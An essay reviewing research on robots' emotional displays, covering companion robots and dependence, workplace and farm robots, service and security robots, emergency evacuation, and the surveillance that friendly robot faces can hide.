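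The best test of whether the display itself helps comes from care homes. In a trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some had sessions with Paro, a robot baby seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it. Others had the same seal with its robotics switched off, and the rest had their usual care. The sessions lasted 15 minutes and took place three times a week for ten weeks.

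Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one. In video recordings, those with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care, but agitation scores on a standard questionnaire did not differ between the groups. The seal's movements and sounds held people's attention. Some of the comfort may have come from having something soft to hold, which a plush toy would provide for much less money.

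Trials in private homes are smaller. Michaelis and Ibtasar left a children's reading companion robot with families for four weeks, without supervision. They analysed 160 videos that the robot recorded in the homes of six families who used it regularly, an average of about one per family per day. The results show that some children will keep using a robot after the first few days, but not how many families would lose interest or whether the robot's expressions kept the children reading.

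### What families did with Cozmo

Families name the emotion a robot displays, and they also respond to it. For *Are You Sad, Cozmo?* (2020), Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik filmed families at home with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot with animated eyes, wheels and a small forklift. They studied, turn by turn, how people responded to one happy animation and one sad one.

After Cozmo's happy animation, people typically carried on with what they were doing, but after the sad one, they regularly went back over what they had just done. Pelikan and colleagues therefore compare sadness to a rewind button. If a girl takes away Cozmo's toy cube and the robot makes a sad noise, she may give the cube back or ask her brother whether Cozmo wanted to keep it. Families had to work out for themselves what was wrong, and they often came up with meanings that the designers had not reported intending. In a game,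 that vagueness gives people something to talk about.

Displays of sadness need more care than displays of happiness in a home robot, because sadness leads people to reconsider their decisions. A sad noise after a clumsy move can improve a game, but the same noise every evening when a child puts the robot on its charger encourages her to reconsider going to bed.

*When a Robot Comes to Life* (Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik, 2022) describes the same field study, in which six Swedish families borrowed Cozmo for one to two weeks. The robot's sound designer had told the researchers that people needed to understand "that it is a living thing", but the families treated it as one only some of the time. In one 60-second episode, Cozmo rolled towards a visitor called Niklas and said his name, and he turned and replied, "yeah, hello". Within the same minute, the group was testing what the robot could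 do and inspecting it as an object.

This is reassuring because it suggests people can enjoy a display without forgetting that it comes from a robot. But that episode involved a teenager and three other people chatting on a sofa. Someone alone with a robot has nobody to laugh with when it gets something wrong. Moving back and forth may also be harder for someone with dementia, and one of the professionals in the android study worried that care home residents were especially likely to mistake a robot for a person.

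### Dependence and displaced company

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, gave the best-known warning about robot companions in *Alone Together* (2011), after years of watching children and older people with robotic toys and pets. She argues that people become attached to what they look after, so a robot that seems to need care can win affection without giving any. A robot also makes few demands. People at first accept it as better than nothing, but Turkle fears that they then come to prefer it to friends and relatives who disappoint them.

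Moflin fits the first part of this argument well. If hugging makes it more expressive, owners see a reward for looking after it, and the hours they have spent on it make it harder to abandon. This is good evidence that designers can encourage attachment, but it does not show that the attachment takes the place of other people.

Turkle describes a 72-year-old woman, whom she calls Miriam, who was upset because her son had broken off contact. Miriam stroked a Paro, a robotic seal, and told it that it was sad and that life was hard. This troubled Turkle because the seal could not understand her. But the son had broken off contact before the seal was there, so it had not displaced him. It would have been much worse if a nurse had seen Miriam with the seal and decided that she no longer needed a visit.

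Better evidence on dependence comes from chatbots. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who had chosen to use it more were lonelier, more dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. A robot with a face and a warm body might have a stronger effect, for better or worse. To find out, researchers could give robots to a random half of the people on a waiting list, then count visits, phone calls and outings in both halves for a year.

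Defenders of companion robots reply that people also bond with pets, toys and household machines. Few parents worry that a teddy bear will replace a child's friends. Banino notes that owners name their robot vacuums, decorate them and even mourn them when they break. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks loving a machine is a sign of illness.

The comparison is weaker as an answer to Turkle. A dog gets attached to its owner in return, and it needs walks, which take the owner outdoors and past other people. A teddy bear never starts a conversation, and the child decides what it feels. The U1 and the Familiar can approach or respond to their owners unprompted, and their makers want them to adapt over months. The Familiar might still compare well with a dog if its nudges get people off the sofa.

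Another reply is that the alternative to a robot is often no company at all. UBTECH counts 118 million "empty-nest" older people in China, and objecting to robots will not bring most of them a daily visitor. One professional in the android study thought it would be the "lesser evil" if some residents mistook a robot for a person, provided the robot put them in touch with a real person. Meeting that condition would address much of Turkle's worry, and a care home can check whether it is met. If staff visits fall after the robots arrive, the robots are replacing human company instead of adding to it. Hille and colleagues likewise want enough staff to supervise the conversations, and want everyone who talks to a robot to know it is artificial.

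### When the company switches it off

Many companion robots depend on their maker's servers, so unlike pets, they can stop working if the company fails, as these companies often do. In 2019 Jibo, a tabletop robot with a swivelling head, told its owners that its servers would soon shut down, thanked them for having it around, and then danced. In December 2024 the American company Embodied told families that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children aged five to ten, would probably stop working. Parents posted videos of their children crying at the news.

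These anecdotes show that some owners really do grieve, as users of the Replika app did, but nobody counted the families who were not upset. Owners of Sony's first Aibo robot dogs held funerals for them at a Japanese temple after the company stopped repairing the robots.

Pets die too, and most people think having one is worth the grief. But a company can do much more about a shutdown than a vet can do about a dog's old age. It can keep basic expressions working without a server, let owners save the robot's memories, and give them months of notice. The local processing that UBTECH advertises for privacy would also help, if the robot can still talk without a connection. These precautions matter far more for parents whose robot has their dead child's face than for the owner of a Mirumi, because the parents could experience a shutdown as a second death.

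Jibo's affectionate farewell wasn't manipulative, since owners had no choice for it to influence. Some may have been glad of a proper goodbye. But such a speech from a robot that is about to go silent could make things worse for a six-year-old. If the company sends a plain letter instead, a parent can choose a better time and better words to tell the child.

### Three machines in one living room

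Ecovacs, best known for robot vacuum cleaners, presented a puppy-like robot called LilMilo at the CES technology fair in January 2026. LilMilo recognises its owner, learns their habits and reacts to petting. TechRadar's *Ecovacs' new launch nearly made me cry during my CES booth tour* (2026) calls it the company's first "emotional companion". A family could therefore have an Ecovacs vacuum cleaner and an Ecovacs companion in the same room that need opposite rules about displaying emotion.

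Greeting its owner at the door is part of LilMilo's job, but a vacuum cleaner that did the same would get in the way. The cleaner often works when nobody is home, and its owner mainly needs to know whether it has finished, is stuck or has a full dustbin. A light and a phone message are enough for all three. A short apologetic beep when it bumps into someone's foot would be harmless, but a lonely look when the floor is clean would only make people feel guilty.

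A furry robot can reward hugs by becoming more expressive, because hugging it is safe, but the same rule on a small home drone would encourage a toddler to reach for the propellers. A drone's face should make people keep their distance while it is flying, and should look cuddly, if at all, only after the propellers have stopped. If the drone has a camera, it also needs a light that shows when it is recording, because a friendly face could distract visitors from the recording.

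Even a companion robot does different jobs during the day, and showing emotion doesn't suit all of them. One woman quoted by Global Times said she would gladly buy a U1 if it could give her emotional support, remind her to take her medicine and call for help when she was ill. A sympathetic face suits emotional support. When the robot reminds her to take a tablet, it should explain what the tablet is for and not look hurt if she refuses. If she collapses, she needs to know that an ambulance is coming and how long it will take, and seeing the robot cry would not help her.

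## Farms, factories and other workplaces

Someone working beside a robot arm mainly needs to know where it will move next, whether it has detected her hand, and whether it has broken down or is only waiting. She is usually busy with something else, and unlike the owner of a companion robot, she probably didn't choose to spend her day with it.

An emotional display can answer some of these questions. A watchful face can mean that the robot has detected someone, and a sad one that it is stuck. No emotion means that the robot is about to swing left, but it can show this by looking towards its next target or projecting its path onto the floor. In *Investigating the Effect of LED Signals and Emotional Displays*, Ibrahim, Kshirsagar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a projected path helped people anticipate a robot's movements. Projection suits a wheeled robot better than an arm moving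 through the air.

Working conditions also limit the choice of signal. Factory noise can drown out speech. *Agricultural Robotics* (2018), a paper on the future of farm robots, mentions workers with gloves or wet and muddy hands. They cannot easily tap a screen to ask a robot why it has stopped, so the robot has to show the reason without being asked. Fields also lack the fences that keep people away from many factory robots. *Food's future*, a review of farm robotics, also mentions dust, strong winds and changing sunlight. Dust and glare would probably hide eyebrows on a screen sooner than a bright lamp.

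A better argument for a face is that workers on the same site may have no language in common. Neither a frown nor a red light needs translation, but somebody has to explain what the red light means. An emotional display should therefore be most useful for giving simple messages, such as "keep away" or "come and help", to untrained people who are close enough to see it. In a factory, visitors fit that description better than people who work there every day.

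### A robot arm with an angry face

Ibrahim's team tested whether adding a face to a signal light helps when a person and a robot arm share a table. Eighteen people, 16 of them men, assembled ten pairs of blocks as fast as they could while the arm delivered half of the pieces. A strip of lights on the arm was green on trips when it would stop if a hand entered its path, and red on trips when it would keep going.

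Everyone did the task three times. In one round, they had only the lights. In another, a tablet also showed a neutral face that reacted when a hand got in the way, looking watchful if the arm would stop and angry if it wouldn't. In the remaining round, the tablet's background also turned green or red before the arm moved. The table gives the averages, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

| | Lights only | Lights and reactive face | Lights and early warning on tablet |
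|---|---|---|---|
| "I was able to anticipate potential collisions" | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| "The robot communicated its intent clearly" | 5.7 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Robot seemed interactive | 4.8 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Seconds with a hand in the arm's path, red light | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Seconds to finish the task | 111 | 115 | 113 |

Of these measures, only the "interactive" rating differed significantly, and only between the lights alone and the reactive face. The rating for clarity rose almost as much, but people's answers varied widely, so a larger experiment might find a real improvement. But when the arm was not going to stop, people's hands spent slightly longer in its path with a face than without one, and they took slightly longer to finish, although both differences could easily be due to chance.

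Unlike the lights, the reactive face showed that the robot had detected a hand, but it looked angry only once the hand was already in the way.

The experiment gave the lights an advantage over the face, because the written instructions explained the lights and the practice round used only them. That is realistic for trained staff, but we can learn little from it about visitors who have never seen either signal. The arm also couldn't push hard enough to hurt anyone, and nobody collided with it. If people were afraid of the machine, they might watch its face more closely, or they might watch only the arm.

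Attention seems to be a large part of the problem. One participant said the face "made me more cautious about its movements", while another barely looked at the robot and kept to an area where a collision was impossible. In pilot trials, the team first put the tablet at head height, but people looking down at their blocks couldn't see it, so the team moved it to the table. A light on the arm is on the part that could hit people, so those watching the arm don't have to look elsewhere for the signal.

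Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yang and Williams in which a robot's happy or angry expressions during noughts and crosses made people 20% more efficient and cut errors by 30%. Players in a game have much more reason to look at the robot than someone assembling blocks against the clock, because the robot is reacting to their moves.

### Reporting a breakdown

*Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests that a robot that fails at a task might also show anger to point out the failure to its human partner, rather than to reveal an inner state. The idea has some appeal, since people grimace at their own mistakes partly for the benefit of whoever is watching. But in Darmstadt, the same expression meant that the arm would not stop. A worker who moves between the two machines could mistake a warning to keep her hands away for a request for help. A factory that used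 both would have to agree on one meaning for anger, as it does for a red light.

Anger also conveys very little about what has gone wrong. In *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots*, Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell (2022) asked how robots in a field should report failures to a supervisor elsewhere. Thirteen people at a university solved word-search puzzles while supervising five simulated robots. A robot could run into the crop, meet an obstacle it could drive around, or get stuck and need someone to go out to it. The supervisor had to give a different spoken command for each problem.

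Five robots with three kinds of failure could produce 15 different reports, and a single sad noise would not distinguish between them. The researchers compared short phrases such as "Error at red", full sentences, coded sounds (a siren for the red robot, a splash for the blue one) and silence, which left people to check a screen.

People liked the phrases best, ranking them 1.4 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.2 for the coded sounds, 2.6 for sentences and 3.8 for silence. One participant found full sentences "highly frustrating", and several people tried to answer before the system had finished talking and had to repeat themselves. People also solved the puzzles fastest with phrases, finding 1.73 words a minute compared with 1.44 in silence, but the differences in speed were not significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people prefer than about how much work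 they get done. None of the participants took part as farmers. A picker who doesn't speak English would also understand the splash sound better than the phrase "Untraversable obstacle."

### What farm workers want

None of those signals was an emotional display, and no published experiment seems to have tested one on a farm robot or drone. So nobody knows whether farm workers would notice such a display, understand it or want it, and laboratory results from robot arms cannot settle the question.

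There is some evidence about what farm workers want from robots in general. Muhammad Malik and two colleagues interviewed fruit pickers in the UK about privacy, safety and inclusion for *Harvesting Perspectives* (2025). Many of these workers are migrants or seasonal labourers, and robot designers rarely consult them. In *Muhammad Malik Explores Worker Perspectives on Agricultural Robots* (2025), an article from STAI CDT, the centre where he is a doctoral student, Malik says workers described unsafe conditions, discrimination and harassment. They worried that robots would bring more surveillance and take away the camaraderie that matters so much in their work.

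The workers also suggested that a robot could do the heavy lifting, spot hazards, help in an emergency or train new pickers. Some hoped that robots could make managers treat people more fairly, for example by holding the workplace to account. These wishes mostly concern what a robot does and whose interests it serves.

The worry about surveillance affects which display is appropriate. A robot that responds to a picker's mood has to watch or listen to her, as it would in a home, but here her manager could get the record. Suppose a cheerful robot carries her strawberries to the packing shed and also logs how many trays she fills in an hour. Its smile may suggest that it is on her side, but she needs a notice, in a language she reads, listing what it records and who sees the figures.

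Fairness is harder to achieve, because a robot's recordings can protect a worker or be used against her. A robot that films a supervisor shouting at a picker also films the picker resting. Clear rules on who may see the recordings could resolve this conflict, but a friendlier face on the robot would not.

Technical experts have somewhat different priorities. *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture* (Pietrantoni, Favilla and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 31 of them in nine European countries about robots that work alongside people. For vehicle assembly, the experts stressed predicting and preventing collisions between robots and workers' exoskeletons. For warehouses, they wanted robots that could handle objects of many sizes without endangering anyone. For vineyards, they wanted machines that were safe on uneven ground and reduced physical strain.

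The experts raised social and ethical concerns and agreed with the pickers about heavy work. But they were generally positive about the robots and had moderate to high trust in them, which is unsurprising because they work in automation. They are well placed to judge whether a robot will tip over on a slope, but the pickers know more about what happens when a supervisor gets a new way to watch them.

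In *Robot-assisted fruit harvesting*, Guevara, Wariyapperuma and colleagues (2024) tested fruit-carrying robots with actual pickers. They warn that a robot can become a burden instead of a help if people meeting it for the first time find it stressful. An emotional display might reduce that stress or add to it, and a similar trial could test which. Researchers could give some of the robots a face and others only a lamp, then count near misses and unnecessary stops and ask pickers which they prefer.

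### Paul the colleague and PR-5 the tool

An employer can make a robot seem more human by giving it a name, even if it has no face. In *Who's Johnny?* (2015), Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, notes that people tend to anthropomorphise robots and describes an experiment in her lab indicating that a name or a story can affect how people respond to one. She argues that whether such framing is welcome depends on the robot's job. It helps a social robot do its job, but it can interfere with the use of a robot as a tool, as when soldiers become attached to a bomb-disposal robot that they are supposed to put at risk.

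Eileen Roesler tested the claim about tools in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (2023). Fifty-one people followed directions from an industrial robot arm to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from one peg to another. Some had read that the arm was a colleague named Paul, and others that it was a tool with the model name PR-5. Partway through, the arm pointed to a wrong peg, and people had to press an emergency button.

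People's average trust in the arm fell from 85 out of 100 before the error to 64 afterwards. The name made no significant difference to either figure. But people thought they understood the arm better when it was called Paul, rating its transparency at 3.0 out of 4, compared with 2.6 when it was called PR-5, even though it worked identically. A worker who wrongly thinks they understand the arm might reach in at the wrong moment.

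This is weak evidence, however. The transparency result was one of a dozen comparisons on the same questionnaire, and some will look significant by chance. Roesler also recruited fewer people than planned. The biggest problem is that people didn't rate Paul as any more human-like than PR-5, so the story may have made little impression once they saw a bare metal arm moving in front of them.

Changing a robot's appearance may matter more. In *Fostering trust in human-robot interaction via perspective-taking and anthropomorphism*, Wittmann, Xie and Kirchner-Krath (2026) had 155 people work with a robot in an industrial simulation game. A human-like design increased emotional distrust, and people began to suspect the robot of bad intentions. Letting people explore the robot's inner workings from its perspective increased their trust in its abilities. By contrast, *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic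 Design on Trust in Industrial Robots* found similar trust in a human-like robot and a mechanical one in a virtual assembly game with 65 people.

Darling's advice about tools therefore looks sound, though mostly because human-like framing does little good in a factory. The evidence that it does harm is mixed. These experiments varied names and looks, not emotional displays.

Employers don't fully control how staff interpret a robot either. In one office, a robot that delivered snacks called somebody by a colleague's name. The staff decided that it had a crush on the colleague, although according to its logs it spoke to the colleague no more than to anyone else.

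### Behind the counter

Darling's argument favours emotional displays at a hotel desk or in a restaurant, where greeting people is part of the job. *Service robots for affective labor* (Dobrosovestnova, Hannibal and Reinboth, 2021), the source of the snack robot, complicates this argument. Affective labour is paid work that produces or changes other people's emotions, such as making a guest feel welcome. It includes the emotional labour that Hochschild described.

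Human workers perform emotional labour in two ways. In surface acting, a receptionist puts on a smile she doesn't feel. In deep acting, she feels what the job requires. A robot can't do either in the same sense, since it has only a small set of expressions for a narrow range of situations. That may be enough to check in a guest who has a booking, but a human receptionist can also depart from the usual script. On 16 March 2020, as Austria was about to close its borders, Dobrosovestnova flew from Stuttgart to Vienna with five other passengers. After the usual safety demonstration, one of the crew chatted cheerfully with a passenger. This might have seemed unprofessional on an ordinary flight, but here it was reassuring.

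When a robot cannot depart from its script, someone else has to deal with the result. Suppose a robot at a hotel desk tells a guest that the hotel has given away his room, then smiles and wishes him a wonderful stay. He will take his anger to the receptionist, who now has to apologise for the robot's smile as well as the booking. The smile adds to the receptionist's emotional labour without helping the guest.

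Something similar happened at the Henn-na hotel in Japan, which used robots as receptionists. Managers hoped the robots would free employees to concentrate on guests, but the employees instead had to maintain the robots and manage guests' dealings with them. Robots do not always add work, however. Dobrosovestnova and colleagues also cite restaurant research by Tuomi and others in which front-line employees spent more time talking with customers. Whether a smiling robot relieves or burdens the staff probably depends more on who handles the cases it can't than on its smile.

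A robot that never stops smiling could also change what employers expect from people. Service workers sometimes break the rules on how they should appear, and if enough of them do so, the rules can change. A robot with fixed behaviour never helps change them in this way. Dobrosovestnova and colleagues also worry that robots designed to look like friendly women reinforce the idea that service work is naturally women's work. Their arguments are about what might happen, and they report no measurements of how a robot's smile affects the people working beside it. Their main complaint is that researchers have mostly studied customers.

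One of its suggestions is to make a robot deliberately less agreeable by having it visibly recoil from unwanted touching. Customers sometimes treat friendliness as something staff owe them, even when the staff feel threatened. Seeing the robot recoil might remind them that service workers have boundaries too. It might also amuse customers who enjoy provoking a reaction, and staff would then have to deal with them as well.

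Employees who work beside the robot are likely to foresee such problems before its designers do, so Dobrosovestnova and colleagues want them to help decide what the robot does and whether it should display emotion at all. A hotel that asks its employees has to be ready for answers unrelated to robots, such as a request for another night receptionist.

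## Security, policing and emergencies

Someone turned away from a door by a security robot has less choice about dealing with it than a hotel guest, who can usually find a human receptionist instead of a robot. Someone trapped under rubble has no choice. These robots may have to get people to obey, calm people in danger, or help a trained crew, and an emotional display that suits one of these jobs can interfere with another. A technician steering a bomb-disposal robot doesn't need it to shout or speak soothingly. An angry shout might clear a doorway but terrify a man with a crushed leg. A soothing voice might help him, but it could also keep office workers at their desks during a fire.

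### Anger at people in the way

Researchers from Sydney tested an aggressive robot guard on people who had not signed up for an experiment. On two Sunday afternoons, they parked a PR2, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, in front of a building's main exit and had it send people to another exit 30 metres away. In one version, the robot held a sign saying the exit was closed, kept looking at whoever was nearest and repeated the instruction in a low voice. In the other, it had no sign, but if people kept coming, it raised its body and spread its arms to show displeasure.

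The calmer robot turned back 29 of 37 people (78%), and the aggressive one 29 of 48 (60%). People noticed the difference, rating the calmer robot's aggression at 1.7 out of 5 and the other's at 2.4, though two people said the aggressive robot looked cute. With so few people, the gap in obedience could be due to chance, and the sign may explain part of it. The experiment gives no reason to think that aggression helps, but it doesn't show that aggression backfires either.

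Anger had a clearer effect on children. Some children stand in front of a robot to stop it from working. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) tested whether an angry reaction would discourage them. Twenty-three children aged 7 to 9 each spent four six-minute breaks in a room with a patrolling robot, which wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem like a new robot. An adult invited the child to block the robot, then went to sit in a corner.

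In one break, the robot only asked the child to move. In the others, it showed one of three kinds of anger. When furious, it spun from side to side, swung its arm and shouted, for example, "Get out of the way, now!" When quietly angry, it looked down, swung its arm as if clenching a fist and spoke in a lower voice. When scolding, it pointed at the child and used long words to lecture about bullying.

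A number from 0 to 100 controlled the robot's displayed anger. It rose by 2 a second while a child blocked the robot and fell by 0.5 a second when the path was clear. The robot showed mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95, so if the number started at zero, a child had to block the robot for about 33 seconds to trigger mild anger and 48 seconds to trigger strong anger. The anger then took more than a minute to subside completely.

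Children blocked the furious robot 2.9 times on average, compared with 4.7 for the robot that only asked. Quiet anger and scolding made no significant difference, although the children could tell that those robots were angry too. Even the furious robot did not significantly reduce the total time children spent blocking it, partly because a few children kept blocking the robot whatever it did. Thirteen children mentioned being curious or amused. One said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say."

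Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that fury worked because it frightened the children, but they did not measure fear directly. The furious robot was also louder and faster, so a loud noise alone might have worked as well. An adult had started the game, so the children may have felt they had permission to be a nuisance. Anger reduced interruptions by about two per break, but it scared some of the children.

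A robot could also display sadness, which may seem gentler. Zibetti and colleagues cite research in which a sad expression signals a need for help and makes people more willing to comply with a request. But Nishiwaki's team reports that earlier attempts to stop children from abusing robots by making the children feel pity did not work well. A child who blocks a robot to see what it will do may find a sad reaction as interesting as any other.

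### Politeness and rank

Other experiments on obedience have varied a robot's wording, manner or role without giving it an emotion. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024), 335 people imagined carrying heavy shopping and competing with a food-delivery robot for a small lift. Some had read that the robot was submissive and would wait, and others that it was dominant and would go first. In a video, the robot then said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and explained that the food would get cold. People who gave way had to wait 30 seconds at their screens. The table gives the percentage who let the robot go first.

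| What people had read | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|
| The robot will wait (two groups for each wording) | 62 and 68 | 50 and 56 |
| The robot will go first | 83 | 65 |

When the robot made no request, between 34% and 48% of people gave way. Babel and colleagues conclude that people liked the polite request better than the command but did not comply with it more, since none of their three comparisons reached statistical significance. However, compliance was higher with the polite request in all three, by 6 to 18 percentage points, so politeness may well have helped. Telling people beforehand that the robot had priority may have helped too. A building manager could do that with a notice by the lift, without making the robot look or sound angry.

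In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues tried to give the robot Pepper an air of authority that did not come from any particular person or organisation by making it seem unusually capable. It chatted freely, paused for irregular lengths of time before replying, moved at an uneven speed, and commented on what a museum visitor was doing behind it. In the study, 942 people in Taiwan watched videos of either this Pepper or a plainer version, then said whether they would agree to four requests from it, such as filling in a questionnaire or walking with it to its charger.

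People agreed to an average of 3.53 requests from the more capable-seeming robot and 3.42 from the plainer one, or about one extra request for every nine people. A guard who has to clear a car park could not rely on an effect this small. People also felt slightly less authority from the more capable-seeming robot, so authority probably doesn't explain why they were more willing to help it. At least 96% of each group agreed to donate 1,000 yen, but the money was imaginary, which made it easy to agree.

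Rank made a larger difference in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021). Thirty-two people did difficult memory and attention tasks, heard Pepper suggest an answer, and could then change their own. For half of them, Pepper ran the experiment with no human in the room. For the rest, a human was in charge and introduced Pepper as a helper. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the helper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women. When Pepper was in charge, it persuaded only about 25% of the men and 45% of the women. Offers of money for right answers also made Pepper more persuasive than threats to take money away for wrong ones.

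The difference between men and women rests on only about 16 people in each version. The result for rank is more useful, but a human had vouched for the helper, and that may have mattered as much as Pepper's lower status. University of Toronto Engineering's *humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* quotes Saunderson's explanation that people may struggle to see a robot as a legitimate authority. If so, a stern face would not solve the problem, because people could still question the robot's right to give them orders.

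A robot guard normally gives orders and threatens penalties, which were the less persuasive choices in this experiment. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) also cites research by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot. It cites another experiment, by Goetz and others, in which people complied more when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. A robot guard should therefore probably sound serious and polite, give a reason, name the person or organisation it works for, and call a human if someone refuses.

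### Fear that hurries people out

A robot that shows fear gives people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on its authority. In *Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect*, Moshkina (2012) had 48 people play inspectors at a mock explosion site, with a small NAO robot as their guide. Partway through the tour, the overhead lights went out. The robot pointed at the damage, said something was wrong, and told the inspector, "we need to evacuate immediately," and then, "Please proceed to the exit."

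The robot used the same words with everyone. With some people, it showed no emotion. With others, it acted nervous after the lights went out, lowering its head, glancing from side to side, clenching its fists and speaking faster in a higher voice. With the rest, it also crouched and put a hand in front of its face, as if afraid.

| | No emotion | Nervous | Nervous and afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to reach a marker on the way out | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
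| People who moved before the robot told them to go to the exit | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 13 |
| People who went past the marker | 50% | over 70% | over 75% |
| How nervous people felt afterwards (1–5) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

This is some of the best evidence for emotional displays in emergencies, because it concerns what people did. But the robot's rapid speech could have hurried people on its own, and the difference in people's speed was only just statistically significant when Moshkina compared both emotional versions with the unemotional one. The robot's display of fear made people more alert, but most of those who moved early soon stopped and asked it what to do next, because they still needed to know where to go.

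Each inspector was also alone with the robot, so the experiment could not show whether fear would spread through a crowd. That risk may be small, since *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) notes that most people in emergencies walk calmly to an exit and follow directions closely, and that few if any panic. This makes a robot that displays fear less dangerous, but clear directions may be enough without the display.

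Computer simulations show how fear could help or harm a crowd. In *Crowd Behavior Simulation with Emotional Contagion in Unexpected Multi-hazard Situations* (2018), simulated people who caught fear from others turned away before they got near the hazard, while those who could not catch it kept walking along their planned route. In *A Cognition-Emotion-Personality Framework for Modeling Human-Like Awareness and Behavior in Emergency Evacuations* (2026), fewer simulated people escaped in the runs that included fear, and only in those runs did physical harm occur. Programmers wrote the rules for how fear affects these people, so we cannot learn from the simulations how real crowds behave. Both effects are plausible, though, because fear can warn people who have not seen the danger and can also make people push at a narrow door.

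Suppose 120 people have to leave a building through a door that lets one person through each second, so leaving takes 120 seconds. If a robot that displays fear gets everyone to the door 2.7 seconds sooner, as in Moshkina's experiment, the building empties at most 2.7 seconds sooner. If the display also makes people push, and this slows the flow through the door by a tenth, getting everyone through takes 133 seconds, and the evacuation takes about ten seconds longer overall than it would without the robot. The numbers other than the 2.7 seconds are invented, but they show why a display that helps one inspector could harm people in a full theatre.

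A robot's display of fear is most useful when a few people have not noticed a danger and have a clear way out. It is a bad idea in a dense crowd or when nobody knows where the exit is. It is also risky when the robot may have misjudged where the danger is. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) notes that people tend to follow even a faulty guide robot, and if it leads them the wrong way, its display of fear will make them reach the danger faster.

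### Calming someone who cannot leave

Someone trapped under a beam can't run away, so a robot that displays fear would only add to their distress. Rescue robots rarely have faces, so Cindy Bethel and Robin Murphy tested whether such robots could calm people through movement, posture, the direction they faced, colour and sound. They had 128 people meet robots in the dark in a cramped mock disaster site. People were calmer with the expressive robots and found them friendlier than the robots that did the job without these displays.

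Bethel and Murphy combined participants' own ratings with physiological measurements, observation and interviews, so their finding is more convincing than one based on a questionnaire alone. They also varied the robot's means of expression with its distance from the person, using three zones from physical contact to 3.66 metres. That makes sense for a robot crawling through rubble, because a coloured light that is useful from three metres away may dazzle someone at arm's length.

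However, the participants knew the disaster was not real. Someone who really is trapped may take a robot's gentle manner as a sign that help is coming. If the robot has lost contact with the rescue team, that belief could do harm, because the person might stop shouting.

### Working beside a crew

Trained crews can become attached to robots that display no emotion. For her dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. The robots looked nothing like people or animals, but many interviewees had named theirs, often after a celebrity, wife or girlfriend (Armstrong, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*). When an explosion destroyed a robot, they were angry at losing expensive equipment, but some also felt a sense of loss. They might add "poor little guy", or say they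 had held a funeral for it.

They told Carpenter that none of this affected whether they sent a robot into danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* describes them as entirely willing to send their robots into minefields. Darling's worry that attachment could stop soldiers from using a robot as a tool is reasonable, but these interviews neither confirm it nor rule it out. Few professionals would tell an interviewer that they had risked a colleague's life to spare a machine, and someone who hesitates for a few seconds may not remember it.

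Carpenter worries about what will happen as military robots come to look more like people or animals, and emotional displays could have a similar effect to a lifelike appearance. In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, people took about twice as long to switch off a robot that begged them not to. If a bomb-disposal robot cowered as it approached a device, its operator might also hesitate.

The interviews suggest another reason to leave out emotional displays. Some soldiers could tell who was operating a robot by the way it moved, and some operators felt that the robot was an extension of themselves. To such a crew, a sudden droop or wobble may mean a weak motor, a poor radio link or a tired colleague at the controls. If the robot also drooped to look sad, the crew would have to work out whether each droop was an emotional display or a real problem. A screen can show what they need to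 know, including the battery level, the radio signal strength and whether the gripper has hold of the wire.

The same robot may still need to express emotion to people other than its operator. If a crew sends it into a collapsed building, it could speak gently to a survivor while its operator sees only camera images and sensor readings. But the operator should be able to hear what it tells the survivor, because she may know that the promised ambulance has been delayed.

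### What a friendly face can hide

A company has good reasons to give a patrol robot a pleasant face, because most of the people it meets have done nothing wrong and some are lost. Seeing a robot can also be reassuring. In *Robots in the City* (2026), people compared pictures of streets with and without robots. One man in his twenties felt that a robot made a street safer at night, when the street seemed dangerous, but "felt like a threat" by day. A woman in her fifties felt safer with a robot in view when she felt that someone was watching over her.

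These are individual comments on pictures, but the woman's remark shows that people do not always object to surveillance they know about, since she saw being watched as the benefit. The objection to a friendly face is that it may keep people from noticing the surveillance and deciding whether they want it. A teenager who chats to a smiling robot outside a shop may not realise that it is recording what he says about his friends.

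The test for manipulation compares the smile with a plain sentence, such as "This robot is recording you, and the shop's security staff can listen." If the teenager would stop talking after reading that, but keeps talking because the robot smiles at him, the smile manipulates him. The company could keep the smile if the robot gave a clear warning before the conversation began, but a small notice on its back would not be enough.

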